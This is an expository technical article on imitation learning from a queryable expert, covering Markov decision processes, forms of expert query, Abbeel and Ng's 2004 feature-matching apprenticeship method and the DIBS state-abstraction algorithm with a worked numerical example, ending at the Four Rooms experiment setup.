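# Learning from an expert policy that can be queried: what it assumes, and how it is used to judge abstractions and policies

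## What it means to query an expert policy

In imitation learning, also called apprenticeship learning, a program learns a task from an expert's behaviour, without a reward signal that measures how well it is doing. The expert can be a person or another program, often one too slow or too large for everyday use. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, define the aim as a policy that performs comparably to the expert's on a reward function the learner never observes. People use the method when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. For example, drivers can steer a car round a bend, but few could write a formula that rewards only good steering.

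In the simplest version, the learner has only recordings of the expert. With query access, it can also name a situation and find out what the expert would do there. For example, a chess student who owns a book of a grandmaster's games has only recordings, while a student with a chess engine, a program that picks moves, can set up any position and see the engine's move, even if no one has ever reached that position in a game. If an opponent's ninth move isn't in the book, the book is no help from move ten onwards, but the student can still query the engine.

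### States, policies and value

Theorists describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), a doctoral thesis on how learners can simplify the worlds they act in, defines one by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

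Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, describe chess in these terms. A state is a board position and an action is a legal move. The rules determine how each move changes the board, and from one player's side the transition also includes the opponent's reply. The reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

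A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. The expert policy is the rule the expert uses to choose actions, and it may be random. For example, a chess grandmaster might open with the king's pawn half the time and the queen's pawn the other half.

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much. The effective length of the task, or its horizon, is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this example. Games that end after a limited number of moves need no discount.

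The value of a policy π in a state s, written V^π(s), is the expected total reward from starting in s and following π, with later rewards discounted. Q^π(s, a) is the same total for taking action a first and following π from then on. The value of a move therefore depends on the policy that follows it, and Narayanan and colleagues based a method of chess assistance on this. A strong engine may recommend a sacrifice that wins with perfect follow-up but loses when a club player has to continue the game. If an assistant may step in only once, the best move to recommend is the one with the highest Q under the human's own policy, which can differ from the engine's choice. In their trial with 20 players and 600 games, this kind of advice significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and for strong players it did as well as the engine's advice.

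A policy also determines how often each state comes up. Abel defines the expert's state distribution as a sum over time steps t of γ^t times the probability that the expert is in state s at step t; multiplying by 1−γ turns these sums into probabilities. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, instead average the probabilities over the T steps of an episode, without discounting. In chess, positions where the player has blundered a queen by move six have almost no weight in a grandmaster's distribution but plenty in a beginner's.

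Most of the mathematics is simpler if the training and evaluation states come from one fixed distribution, usually the expert's. This fixed-state-distribution premise holds as long as the expert chooses the actions. Once the learner acts for itself, its choices determine which states occur, and one mistake can lead it to states where it makes more, a problem called compounding error.

### Whose states the questions concern

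Recorded demonstrations are the weakest form of access to an expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) formalise them in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* as a set of independent trajectories that the expert produced in advance. After that, the learner can consult neither the expert nor the environment.

A learner that can query the expert in states the expert reaches can learn more than it would from a recording of those states, because the answers can include moves that the expert considered likely but did not play. Abel assumes query access to an expert policy that itself controls the process, so every query concerns a state that the expert has reached. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a variant for combinatorial problems such as scheduling and routing, in which the expert labels one batch of observed states and training then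 continues without it. This suits an expert whose time is expensive. However, reaching the expert's states can also take queries. Judah and colleagues point out that if the only way to run the expert policy is to ask for its action and carry it out, a learner that wants a sample from step 50 of an episode must first make 49 other queries.

In interactive querying, the learner asks the expert about states that the learner's own behaviour has reached. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a formal version in which the learner runs a policy for an episode and the expert labels each state along the way with the action it would have taken there. The best-known algorithm of this type is DAgger. In the chess example, the student plays a game alone and afterwards asks the engine what it would have played in each position. Robotics has looser forms. The survey *Physical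 AI* (2026) lists expert labels, robots that request help, and humans who take over the controls, each with a different trade-off between coverage, safety and expert effort.

Whether the expert labels states from its own trajectories or the learner's can matter more than how many states it labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a comparison on a robot that pulls objects out of clutter. Trained on 26,373 labels from trajectories the expert controlled, the robot succeeded in 66.7% of test attempts. With the same number of labels and the same amount of training, but with states from the learner's own attempts included, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the expert-controlled data to 111,555 labels raised success to only 78.8%.

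The most generous assumption is that the learner can ask the expert about any state. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, write that standard algorithms rely on an expert that can give the optimal action "at any queried state", and that the number of queries is often prohibitive. A learner that can ask about any state can also ask useless questions. Judah and colleagues give the example of balancing a bicycle. A learner that picks states uniformly at random will often ask what to do when the bicycle is already falling past recovery, where no answer is useful because every action ends in a crash. In their experiments on the bicycle and on a cart that balances a pole, learners that ignored how often states occur did poorly for this reason.

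The fixed pool lies between these forms. The learner can choose which states from a large collection to send to the expert, but cannot invent new ones. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) distinguishes this from demonstrations and from a generator that proposes new states based on earlier answers. The pool need not come from the expert or the learner. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games played by people of every strength on the website Lichess, extracted about 530 million positions, and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate them all.

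### What the expert returns

Most often, the expert answers a query with a single action. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines this action as one draw from the expert's probabilities in that state. If the expert is deterministic, one draw shows what it always does there. If it is random, the learner sees only one possible move and has to estimate the probabilities. An opening that the grandmaster plays one time in a hundred will be missing from most sets of fifty answers. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the error in this estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the number of possible actions. They also prove that a learner can come close to the expert's total reward with fewer samples than it would need to estimate the probabilities accurately.

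An expert that is a program can often return all its action probabilities in one query, whereas hundreds of sampled actions would only approximate them. Human experts can rarely do this, since few people know how likely they were to choose a different action.

A third possibility is that a query returns the expert's Q-values, its estimates of what each action is worth. Unlike action probabilities, Q-values show how much the expert stands to gain or lose by acting differently, so they carry information about the hidden reward. Viano and colleagues put algorithms that use this kind of feedback in a separate class, and observe that a learner that sees only actions has no obvious way to estimate these values.

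Ruoss and colleagues collected all of these except the probabilities: Stockfish's best move, its estimate of the chance of winning from each position, and its estimate for every legal move. A network with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles when trained on the per-move estimates, 77.5% when trained on the position estimates, and 65.7% when trained on the best moves. A position has about thirty legal moves, so the per-move data held roughly thirty times as many labels. When the researchers trained all three versions on equal amounts of data, they found that the extra labels accounted for most of the advantage of the per-move estimates.

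### What query access takes for granted

The idea of asking an expert sounds innocent, and it rests on several assumptions that can fail.

Querying an expert assumes that it can answer in states it would never reach. A policy covers every state by definition, and Stockfish will find a move even in an absurd position. People are less reliable. *HG-DAgger* (2018) argues that human drivers and pilots depend on feedback from the machine they control, and that their labels get worse when someone else is steering and their chosen action never takes effect. Their answers may then describe a policy they would not follow if they were in control.

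*The expert answers consistently.* The expert may choose actions at random, as long as their probabilities depend only on the state. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that human teachers act on memory as well as on the current situation, so they may respond differently when they meet the same state twice. In principle, adding recent history to the state fixes this, but it makes the set of states much larger.

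One assumption is that the expert sees what the learner sees. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) considers a fruit-picking robot whose teacher has information that the robot lacks. The robot should turn a doubtful fruit to inspect all sides, but the teacher never needs to do this, so the robot never learns it. *RAIL* (2026) tests cases where only the teacher has privileged information, and treats the resulting shortfall as irreducible for a student that merely copies an unconstrained teacher. Chess has a mild version of this problem, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues see the current board without the earlier moves, so they cannot tell that a repetition is coming. The researchers marked any candidate move that would trigger the rule as a draw, but the networks still could not plan to avoid such draws.

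Learning from an expert assumes that the expert is worth imitating, but the definition does not require the expert to be optimal. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, and Abel allows the reference policy to be the agent's own from an earlier episode. Success is usually measured by regret, the expert's value minus the learner's, so a learner that matches a weak expert has zero regret but still performs poorly. Judah and colleagues also assume that the expert is helpful, which an expert pursuing its own rewards might not be.

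The learner does not know the expert's reward function in any of these settings. The chess example is a little misleading here, because chess players know what counts as winning. A closer comparison is a student who can see the engine's moves but has never been told the object of the game. This student could learn to play well and still be wrong about the object, since more than one reward function can fit the same moves.

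### Two terms for comparing learner and expert

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose the expert opens with the king's pawn and the queen's pawn equally often, while the learner opens with the king's pawn nine times in ten and the queen's pawn otherwise. The divergence from expert to learner is then about 0.74 bits. From learner to expert it is about 0.53 bits, so the order matters. If the learner never makes a move that the expert sometimes makes, the divergence from expert to learner is infinite, however rare the move. Abel measures a learner's departure from the expert by computing this divergence in each state and averaging over the expert's state distribution.

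Realizability is the assumption that the learner's class of models contains what it is trying to learn. Foster and colleagues assume the class contains the expert's policy, while Viano and colleagues assume it contains the expert's Q function, which in some problems is much easier to represent. Without realizability, a learner can fall short even with unlimited data. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with 270 million parameters, reached a tournament rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, and they could not say whether more scale would close the gap.

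Realizability can also fail when the learner uses a state abstraction, which is a function that sorts states into groups. The learner must then act the same way in every state in a group. If the expert attacks in one position and defends in another, and the abstraction puts both in the same group, no policy over the groups can match the expert's.

### Four questions for any case

Four questions define any use of expert queries. Does the learner ask for an action, action probabilities, or a value estimate? Whose policy generates the states where it asks? What assumptions about the expert, the learner's models, and the state transitions does the result require? What does the score measure?

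The last is the easiest to get wrong. A chess program may choose the engine's move in nine positions out of ten and still lose most of its games because of its move in the tenth, so usually matching the expert's actions does not guarantee matching its value. Another program may match the engine's value by winning as often, even though it plays quite different openings. Neither result is enough to infer the program's values, meaning the reward function that its behaviour serves. To learn those, one would have to see how it plays under different rewards, such as when a draw counts as much as a win.

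## Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method: matching an expert from demonstrations alone

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that a learner with recorded demonstrations and a model of its environment can earn nearly as much reward as the expert without asking the expert anything, even if it never finds out what the reward is. The recordings don't need to include the expert's actions, because the method uses only the states.

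Their main example was highway driving, where a driver weighs speed against keeping a safe following distance, staying in preferred lanes and not changing lanes too often. Replaying a recorded drive would not work, since the traffic is different every time. Their algorithm instead estimates a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning, and then searches for a policy that does well under it.

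### Reward as a weighted sum of features

The method assumes that the designer can list what matters in a task without knowing how much each item matters. Each state s is described by k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 written together as φ(s). In driving, one feature could be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The reward, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The learner knows the features but not the weights w*, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

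The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features when π chooses the actions:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The feature expectation for the middle lane is the discounted time the car spends there. With γ = 0.99, a car that never leaves that lane has a total of 100. The value of π, averaged over starting states, is w*·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same average value whatever the weights are.

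An approximate match gives approximately the same reward. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε. Then:

1. V(π) − V(π_E) = w*·(μ(π) − μ_E), because the reward is a weighted sum of the features.
2. |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths.
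3. ‖w*‖ ≤ 1, so the difference in value is at most ε.

The argument holds for every w* of bounded size at once, so the learner doesn't need to know the right one. It also doesn't assume a fixed state distribution. The learner computes μ(π) from the states that its own policy reaches, so μ(π) already includes the effects of any mistake that takes it to states the expert never reaches. Ho and Ermon (2016) likewise point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning in general avoids the compounding error that affects methods fitted to single decisions, because it compares whole trajectories.

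### The algorithm

The remaining problem is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that most favour the expert over the policies in the collection. The margin is the expert's lead, under w, over the best of those policies.
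3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use w as the reward and find the best policy for it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the collection contains, for any weights of length at most 1, a policy that performs at most ε worse than the expert. That policy depends on the weights, and the true weights are unknown. The designer can test the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, so with the right probabilities they are within ε of μ_E.

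Suppose, for example, that a car can choose freely between two lanes and the only features record which lane it is in. The expert spends 70% of its discounted time on the left, so with γ = 0.99 its feature expectations are (70, 30). The algorithm might start with a policy that always stays left, whose feature expectations are (100, 0). The weights that most favour the expert over this policy reward the right lane and penalise the left, and the best policy under them always stays right, which gives (0, 100). No weights favour the expert over both policies, so the algorithm stops. A learner that stays left on 70% of its drives and right on the rest has the same feature expectations as the expert.

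This learner never changes lanes, although the expert may do so every minute. According to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many policies usually satisfy the matching condition. Ho and Ermon show that matching how often the expert visits every combination of state and action would single out one policy, the expert's own.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

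k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1−γ)ε)).

They also showed that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) recorded trajectories are enough to succeed with probability at least 1−δ. Neither bound depends on the number of states, which is an advantage in large problems, but both are loose. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 95% chance of success and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible reward, the second bound is about 100,000 trajectories, far more than the method needed in practice.

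### The grid world and the driving simulator

The first experiment used grids of 128 by 128 cells. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves sent it in a random direction instead. Abbeel and Ng divided each grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells and gave each block a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward. There was one feature per block, and the expert was an optimal policy. Averaged over 20 grids, the method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A version that knew in advance which blocks carried rewards, though not how large they were, needed even fewer.

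Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler learners. The first copied the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations. The other two used a single rule for all 256 cells of a block, either the expert's most common action there or a random draw in the expert's proportions. They beat the first learner when data was scarce, but they never reached the expert's performance with any amount of data, because one rule per block cannot express the expert's policy. These two learners used the blocks as a state abstraction, which was a poor one for the policy because the best move varies within a block. The same blocks describe the reward perfectly, since it is constant within each one.

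In the second experiment, a simulated car drove along a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, some of them deliberately bad, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. The researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

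The learned policies visibly resembled the demonstrations in all five cases. In the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in that lane and the learner 60.4%. The match was looser in the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. There the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%, though their collision figures were similar, at 11.7% and 13.3%. This experiment had no true reward to measure performance against, so Abbeel and Ng could test that part of the guarantee only in the grid world.

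### Matching performance without recovering the reward

The car experiment also produced weights, including those for the fifth style, in which the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any in the way.

| Feature | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Off the road, left | 0 | 0 | −0.011 |
| Left lane | 0 | 0 | −0.277 |
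| Middle lane | 1 | 1 | 0.813 |
| Right lane | 0 | 0 | −0.510 |
| Off the road, right | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

The first two columns are shares of driving time, and they agree almost exactly. The middle lane has by far the largest weight, as it should. But the weights also penalise the left and right lanes heavily and driving on the grass hardly at all. Going by these lane weights, if the middle lane were closed, a car would drive on the grass rather than use another lane. The demonstration gives no evidence that the driver wanted this, since the driver never left the middle lane.

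Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the learned weights, although they thought most of them made intuitive sense. The proof depends only on matching the expert's feature expectations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as the method's practical advantage, because a designer can get good behaviour without the harder task of finding the true weights. That task has no unique answer. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, and that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, prefers to call the learned reward a classifier. In each round, the weights pick out whatever distinguishes the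 expert from the policies collected so far, whether or not the expert cares about it.

The difference matters when the environment changes. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the expert, and a policy that fits one road may fail on another. A correct reward function would still apply on the new road, and the learner could use it to work out a new policy. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in as few as two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity that prevents this kind of transfer. The paper's algorithms let the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates, which is a kind of query, though it requires much more from the expert than a request for a single action.

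Matching also makes the learner perform as well or as badly as the expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire tested this in a similar driving simulator with an expert that drove slowly and tried to crash. The expert hit other cars 2.23 times per second, and the 2004 method produced a learner with the same collision rate. Their own method had no collisions, because it assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad and can use this knowledge to improve on the expert. It also needs fewer rounds, on the order of log k instead of k log k.

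### What the method needs in place of queries

The 2004 method uses computation instead of querying the expert, so it needs known dynamics or a simulator. In each round, the learner solves a complete reinforcement learning problem and evaluates the resulting policy, which it could not do with recordings alone. The solver must also be good enough to match the expert's feature expectations. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot. The weights may then come to reward stars above all else, and the learner may score very few points chasing them, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

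The features have to capture what the expert cares about. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, performance falls by an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. Neu and Szepesvári add that the features also have to be scaled correctly, because the guarantee covers only weights of bounded size. If collisions matter a thousand times more than that bound allows, a small mismatch in collisions can lower performance by a thousand times ε. In their experiments on 10 by 10 grids, adding random noise to the features raised the method's error from 0.047 to 0.247, though results varied widely between runs. They measured error as disagreement with the expert's action probabilities, which the 2004 method does not try to minimise, so the test is somewhat unfair to it.

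*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) reports a failure that is harder to excuse. On a simulated highway with many irrelevant features, the 2004 method mispredicted 38.6% of a law-abiding driver's actions, compared with 42.7% for a random policy and 22.9% for the paper's own method. Even on feature expectations, which the 2004 method is designed to match, its distance from the expert was 0.202, compared with 0.220 for the random policy. A designer who doesn't know which features matter therefore can't list every candidate and rely on the algorithm to pick out the relevant ones.

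Later work relaxed both requirements. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn unknown dynamics from a teacher's trajectories and the learner's own trial runs when the reward is known. Ho and Ermon removed the need for both a model and a short list of hand-picked features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, returned to matching feature expectations, but their learner discovers the features itself and can imitate from a single demonstration without action labels. Like Ho and Ermon's learner, it still has to practise in the environment.

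## Compressing a grid world by the expert's choices

Abbeel and Ng fixed the blocks of their grid in advance, and learners that had to follow one rule per block never matched the expert. In *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) instead grouped states by the expert's choices. They asked how many groups a learner needs to decide much as the expert does, and treated this as a data compression problem. Their algorithm, DIBS (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction), groups states in which the expert acts similarly. On an 11 by 11 grid, four groups were enough for a policy almost as good as the expert's.

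Abel's thesis repeats this work and also tests whether the groups help a learner that has to find a good policy by trial and error. They helped at first but held the learner back later.

### Rate and distortion

In information theory, entropy measures how far data can be compressed. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is roughly the average number of bits per message under the best possible code, one that gives frequent messages short codewords and rare messages long ones. Four equally likely messages have an entropy of 2 bits. If one message occurs 70% of the time and another 30%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and if the message is always the same, the entropy is zero.

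In rate-distortion theory, an encoder turns each message x into a codeword x̃, and several messages may share a codeword, so detail can be lost. A distortion function d(x, x̃) measures how bad it is to receive x̃ in place of x. The rate is the number of bits per message needed to identify the codeword. It is at least the mutual information I(X; X̃), the amount by which learning the codeword reduces uncertainty about the message. The mutual information ranges from zero, when all messages share one codeword, to the entropy of the messages, when each message has its own.

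A code with a lower rate generally has a higher distortion. To find the best compromise, one minimises

I(X; X̃) + β · E[d(x, x̃)],

where β sets the price of distortion. At β = 0 distortion costs nothing, so the best code maps every message to the same codeword. As β grows, the code keeps more detail. The encoder that solves the problem picks codeword x̃ for message x with a probability proportional to p(x̃) · exp(−β d(x, x̃)), so it favours codewords that are already common and that distort the message little. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this encoder by alternating between that formula and a fresh count of how often each codeword occurs. For a given set of codewords and a given distortion function, it always reaches the best solution.

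### The information bottleneck

The weak point is that somebody has to choose the distortion function. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives the example of recorded speech. A transcript keeps all the words and takes up far less space than the sound. But a distortion function that compares sound waves would rate it as a terrible copy, and it would indeed be useless to someone who wants to know who was speaking.

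Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a second variable Y that the code should help to predict, such as the words or the speaker's identity. The encoder then minimises I(X̃; X) − β · I(X̃; Y), so each bit it keeps about the message X adds 1 to the objective, and each bit the code provides about Y subtracts β.

A distortion function follows from this choice. The information about Y that the code loses is

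I(X; Y) − I(X̃; Y) = E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x̃))],

which is the average KL divergence from the prediction one would make knowing the message to the prediction one would make knowing only the codeword. Since I(X; Y) is fixed, earning credit for information about Y amounts to paying for this divergence. Two messages can share a codeword cheaply if they imply nearly the same thing about Y, however different they look otherwise. The cost of this flexibility is that the iterative algorithm may now stop at a solution that no small change improves but that is not the best one overall.

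Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replaced the original method's penalty on mutual information with a penalty on the entropy of the codewords, H(X̃). Mutual information is zero for an encoder that assigns every message to a codeword at random, ignoring its content, even if it uses hundreds of codewords. In their experiments, the original method produced such encoders when β was small. With the entropy penalty, the solution is a deterministic encoder, which always sends a given message to the same codeword. The new method also converged two to five times faster on their synthetic data.

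### From messages to states

To apply this to an expert, Abel and colleagues took the message to be a state drawn from the expert's state distribution ρ_E, the codeword to be the group φ(s) that contains the state, and the variable to predict to be the expert's action. A policy π_φ over the groups plays the part of the prediction. Their objective is

J[φ] = |S_φ| + β · E[V of the expert in s − V of the group policy in φ(s)],

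where |S_φ| is the number of groups and the average runs over states drawn from ρ_E. With β = 10, for example, an extra group is worth having only if it reduces the average loss of value by more than 0.1.

They knew of no efficient way to minimise this. It would also require the rewards, which an apprentice does not have. They therefore minimised a stand-in:

Ĵ[φ] = H(S_φ) + β · E[KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|φ(s)))].

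The stand-in for J replaces the number of groups with their entropy, and the lost value with the divergence from the expert's action probabilities. Neither term involves rewards. Abel and colleagues proved that a function of the stand-in is an upper bound on J. Their proof uses one inequality that limits the loss of value when the expected divergence is small, and another that relates entropy to the number of groups.

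The entropy inequality counts only groups whose probability exceeds a small threshold δ, and there are at most H / (δ log₂(1/δ)) of them. This bound is loose, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, four equally common groups have an entropy of 2 bits, and with δ = 0.01 the bound is about 30. The inequality also fails when there is only one group, because the entropy is zero and so is the bound. Adding one to the bound fixes this for any δ up to 1/4.

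Entropy and group count can also rank abstractions differently. A group that the expert visits once in a thousand steps adds one to the count but only about 0.01 bits to the entropy. DIBS can therefore keep a separate group for a rarely visited corner with little penalty.

### Why one group per expert action falls short

Abel and colleagues reject grouping states by the expert's action, which would give one group for each action the expert uses, such as a group for the states where it goes up and another for those where it goes right. Theorists call this a π*-irrelevance abstraction when the expert is optimal. One of their reasons for rejecting it is that an expert that acts at random has no single action per state. If it goes up 60% of the time in one cell and 45% of the time in another, neither cell clearly belongs to an "up" group.

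Such a grouping also reproduces the expert's choices exactly, with no way to accept a small loss in return for fewer groups. Abel and colleagues also object that groupings this aggressive make learning harder and void the guarantees of standard learning algorithms. A group of all the states where the right move is up may contain a cell next to the goal and a cell twenty steps away, and a learner that hasn't yet found the right move must treat them as the same place.

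### The algorithm, line by line

DIBS takes as input the expert's action probabilities π_E, the expert's state distribution ρ_E, the decision process itself, the price β, a tolerance Δ and a maximum number of rounds. It then runs as follows:

1. Put each state in a group at random, with as many groups available as there are states.
2. Give each group a random policy.
3. Give each group a random weight.
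4. Repeat steps 5 to 9 until the rounds run out.
5. Score every group g for every state s: log₂ ρ(g) − β · KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|g)), where ρ(g) is the group's weight.
6. Move each state to the group with its highest score.
7. Set each group's weight to the total probability of its states under ρ_E.
8. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's action probabilities in its states, weighted by ρ_E.
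9. If the groups, weights and policies have all changed by no more than Δ, stop.
10. Return the groups and their policies.

The log₂ ρ(g) term in step 5 favours groups that already hold a lot of probability, which Strouse and Schwab call a "rich-get-richer" scheme. The divergence term favours groups whose policy is close to the expert's in that state. An empty group has zero weight, so its score is minus infinity and it can never regain a state. The number of non-empty groups can therefore only fall, which is why the algorithm starts with so many.

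The averaging in step 8 gives each group the policy with the lowest expected divergence from the expert. Strouse and Schwab make this kind of update with the new grouping, while Abel's thesis prints steps 7 and 8 with the previous round's grouping, which delays each correction by a round.

In step 5, a state's scores depend only on the expert's action probabilities there. DIBS therefore always moves two states with the same probabilities to the same group, unless groups tie exactly, even if one state is next to the goal and the other is far away. The papers do not mention this consequence. It makes the groups at least as coarse as a grouping by exact action probabilities, so the objection about learning applies to DIBS too.

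### One update by hand

Suppose there are four states, A to D, and two actions, up and right. The expert spends 40% of its time in A, 30% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D, and goes up with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The natural grouping is A with B and C with D. But suppose the algorithm has reached a round in which group 1 contains A, B and C, and group 2 contains only D.

Group 1 has a weight of 0.9. Its probability of going up is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.71. Group 2 has a weight of 0.1 and goes up with probability 0.1. With β = 5, step 5 gives these scores:

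| State | Share of time | Expert goes up | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.92 | −16.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −13.15 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −4.20 | −3.64 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | −6.11 | −3.32 | 2 |

For state C, the divergence from group 1 is 0.81 bits and from group 2 only 0.06. The score for group 1 is log₂ 0.9 − 5 × 0.81 = −4.20, and for group 2 it is log₂ 0.1 − 5 × 0.06 = −3.64. Group 2 scores higher although it is one-ninth the size of group 1, because its policy is much closer to the expert's in C.

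Steps 7 and 8 then give group 1 a weight of 0.7 and a 0.86 probability of going up, and group 2 a weight of 0.3 and a 0.17 probability of going up. The stand-in objective has fallen from 1.63 to 0.95. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The two groups keep about 96% of the information that the four states carry about the expert's next action.

With β = 1, the same starting point leads to a single group. Group 1 now has the higher score for every state, including D, so group 2 loses all its states and never regains any. This is the right result for β = 1, because a single group gives a lower objective (0.34) than the natural pair of groups (0.90).

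With β = 3, no state moves, so the algorithm keeps A, B and C in one group and D in the other. The objective, which the algorithm minimizes, is 1.16 for this grouping, compared with 0.92 for the natural grouping and 1.02 for a single group. The information bottleneck cannot rule out local optima like this one. A common remedy is to start many times and keep the best result, as *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) does when it uses the deterministic bottleneck to cluster data.

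### What the algorithm needs from the expert

Abel assumes extensive query access to the expert. Step 8 requires the expert's probability for every action in every state, including states the expert seldom visits. A few sampled answers per state would not be enough.

Sampling can also keep a state out of a group permanently. If the learner never sees the expert take a certain action in any of the group's states, the group's policy gives that action a probability of zero. The divergence from any state where the expert does take the action is then infinite. Abel and colleagues avoided this in their grid by making the expert choose at random 5% of the time.

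The algorithm also needs ρ_E, the expert's state distribution. A learner can calculate it from the expert's policy and a model of the environment, or estimate it by watching the expert for a long time. The algorithm takes the decision process as an input, but its steps use only the states and actions, so the transitions matter only for calculating ρ_E.

DIBS also assumes a fixed state distribution, since the expert controls the process throughout. Abel lists removing this assumption first among his open problems, and the thesis includes a trial of a DIBS variant in which the learner is in control.

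Another extension in the thesis, which summarises work led by Kavosh Asadi, requires less. The learner has recorded trajectories from an approximately optimal policy on several training tasks, and a neural network learns to assign states to groups that make those trajectories as likely as possible. Unlike a table, the network can also assign states that never appeared in the recordings, which is necessary in continuous environments, where a learner may never see the same state twice. The method's guarantee still assumes that the training and test states come from one fixed distribution, although the task may change.

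### Four Rooms

The main experiment used Four Rooms, a standard test in which walls divide an 11 by 11 grid into four connected rooms. The learner can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. The learner starts in the bottom left corner, and the task ends when it reaches the top right corner, where it receives the only reward, which is 1. The discount factor is 0.99. The expert follows an optimal policy except that 5% of its moves are random.

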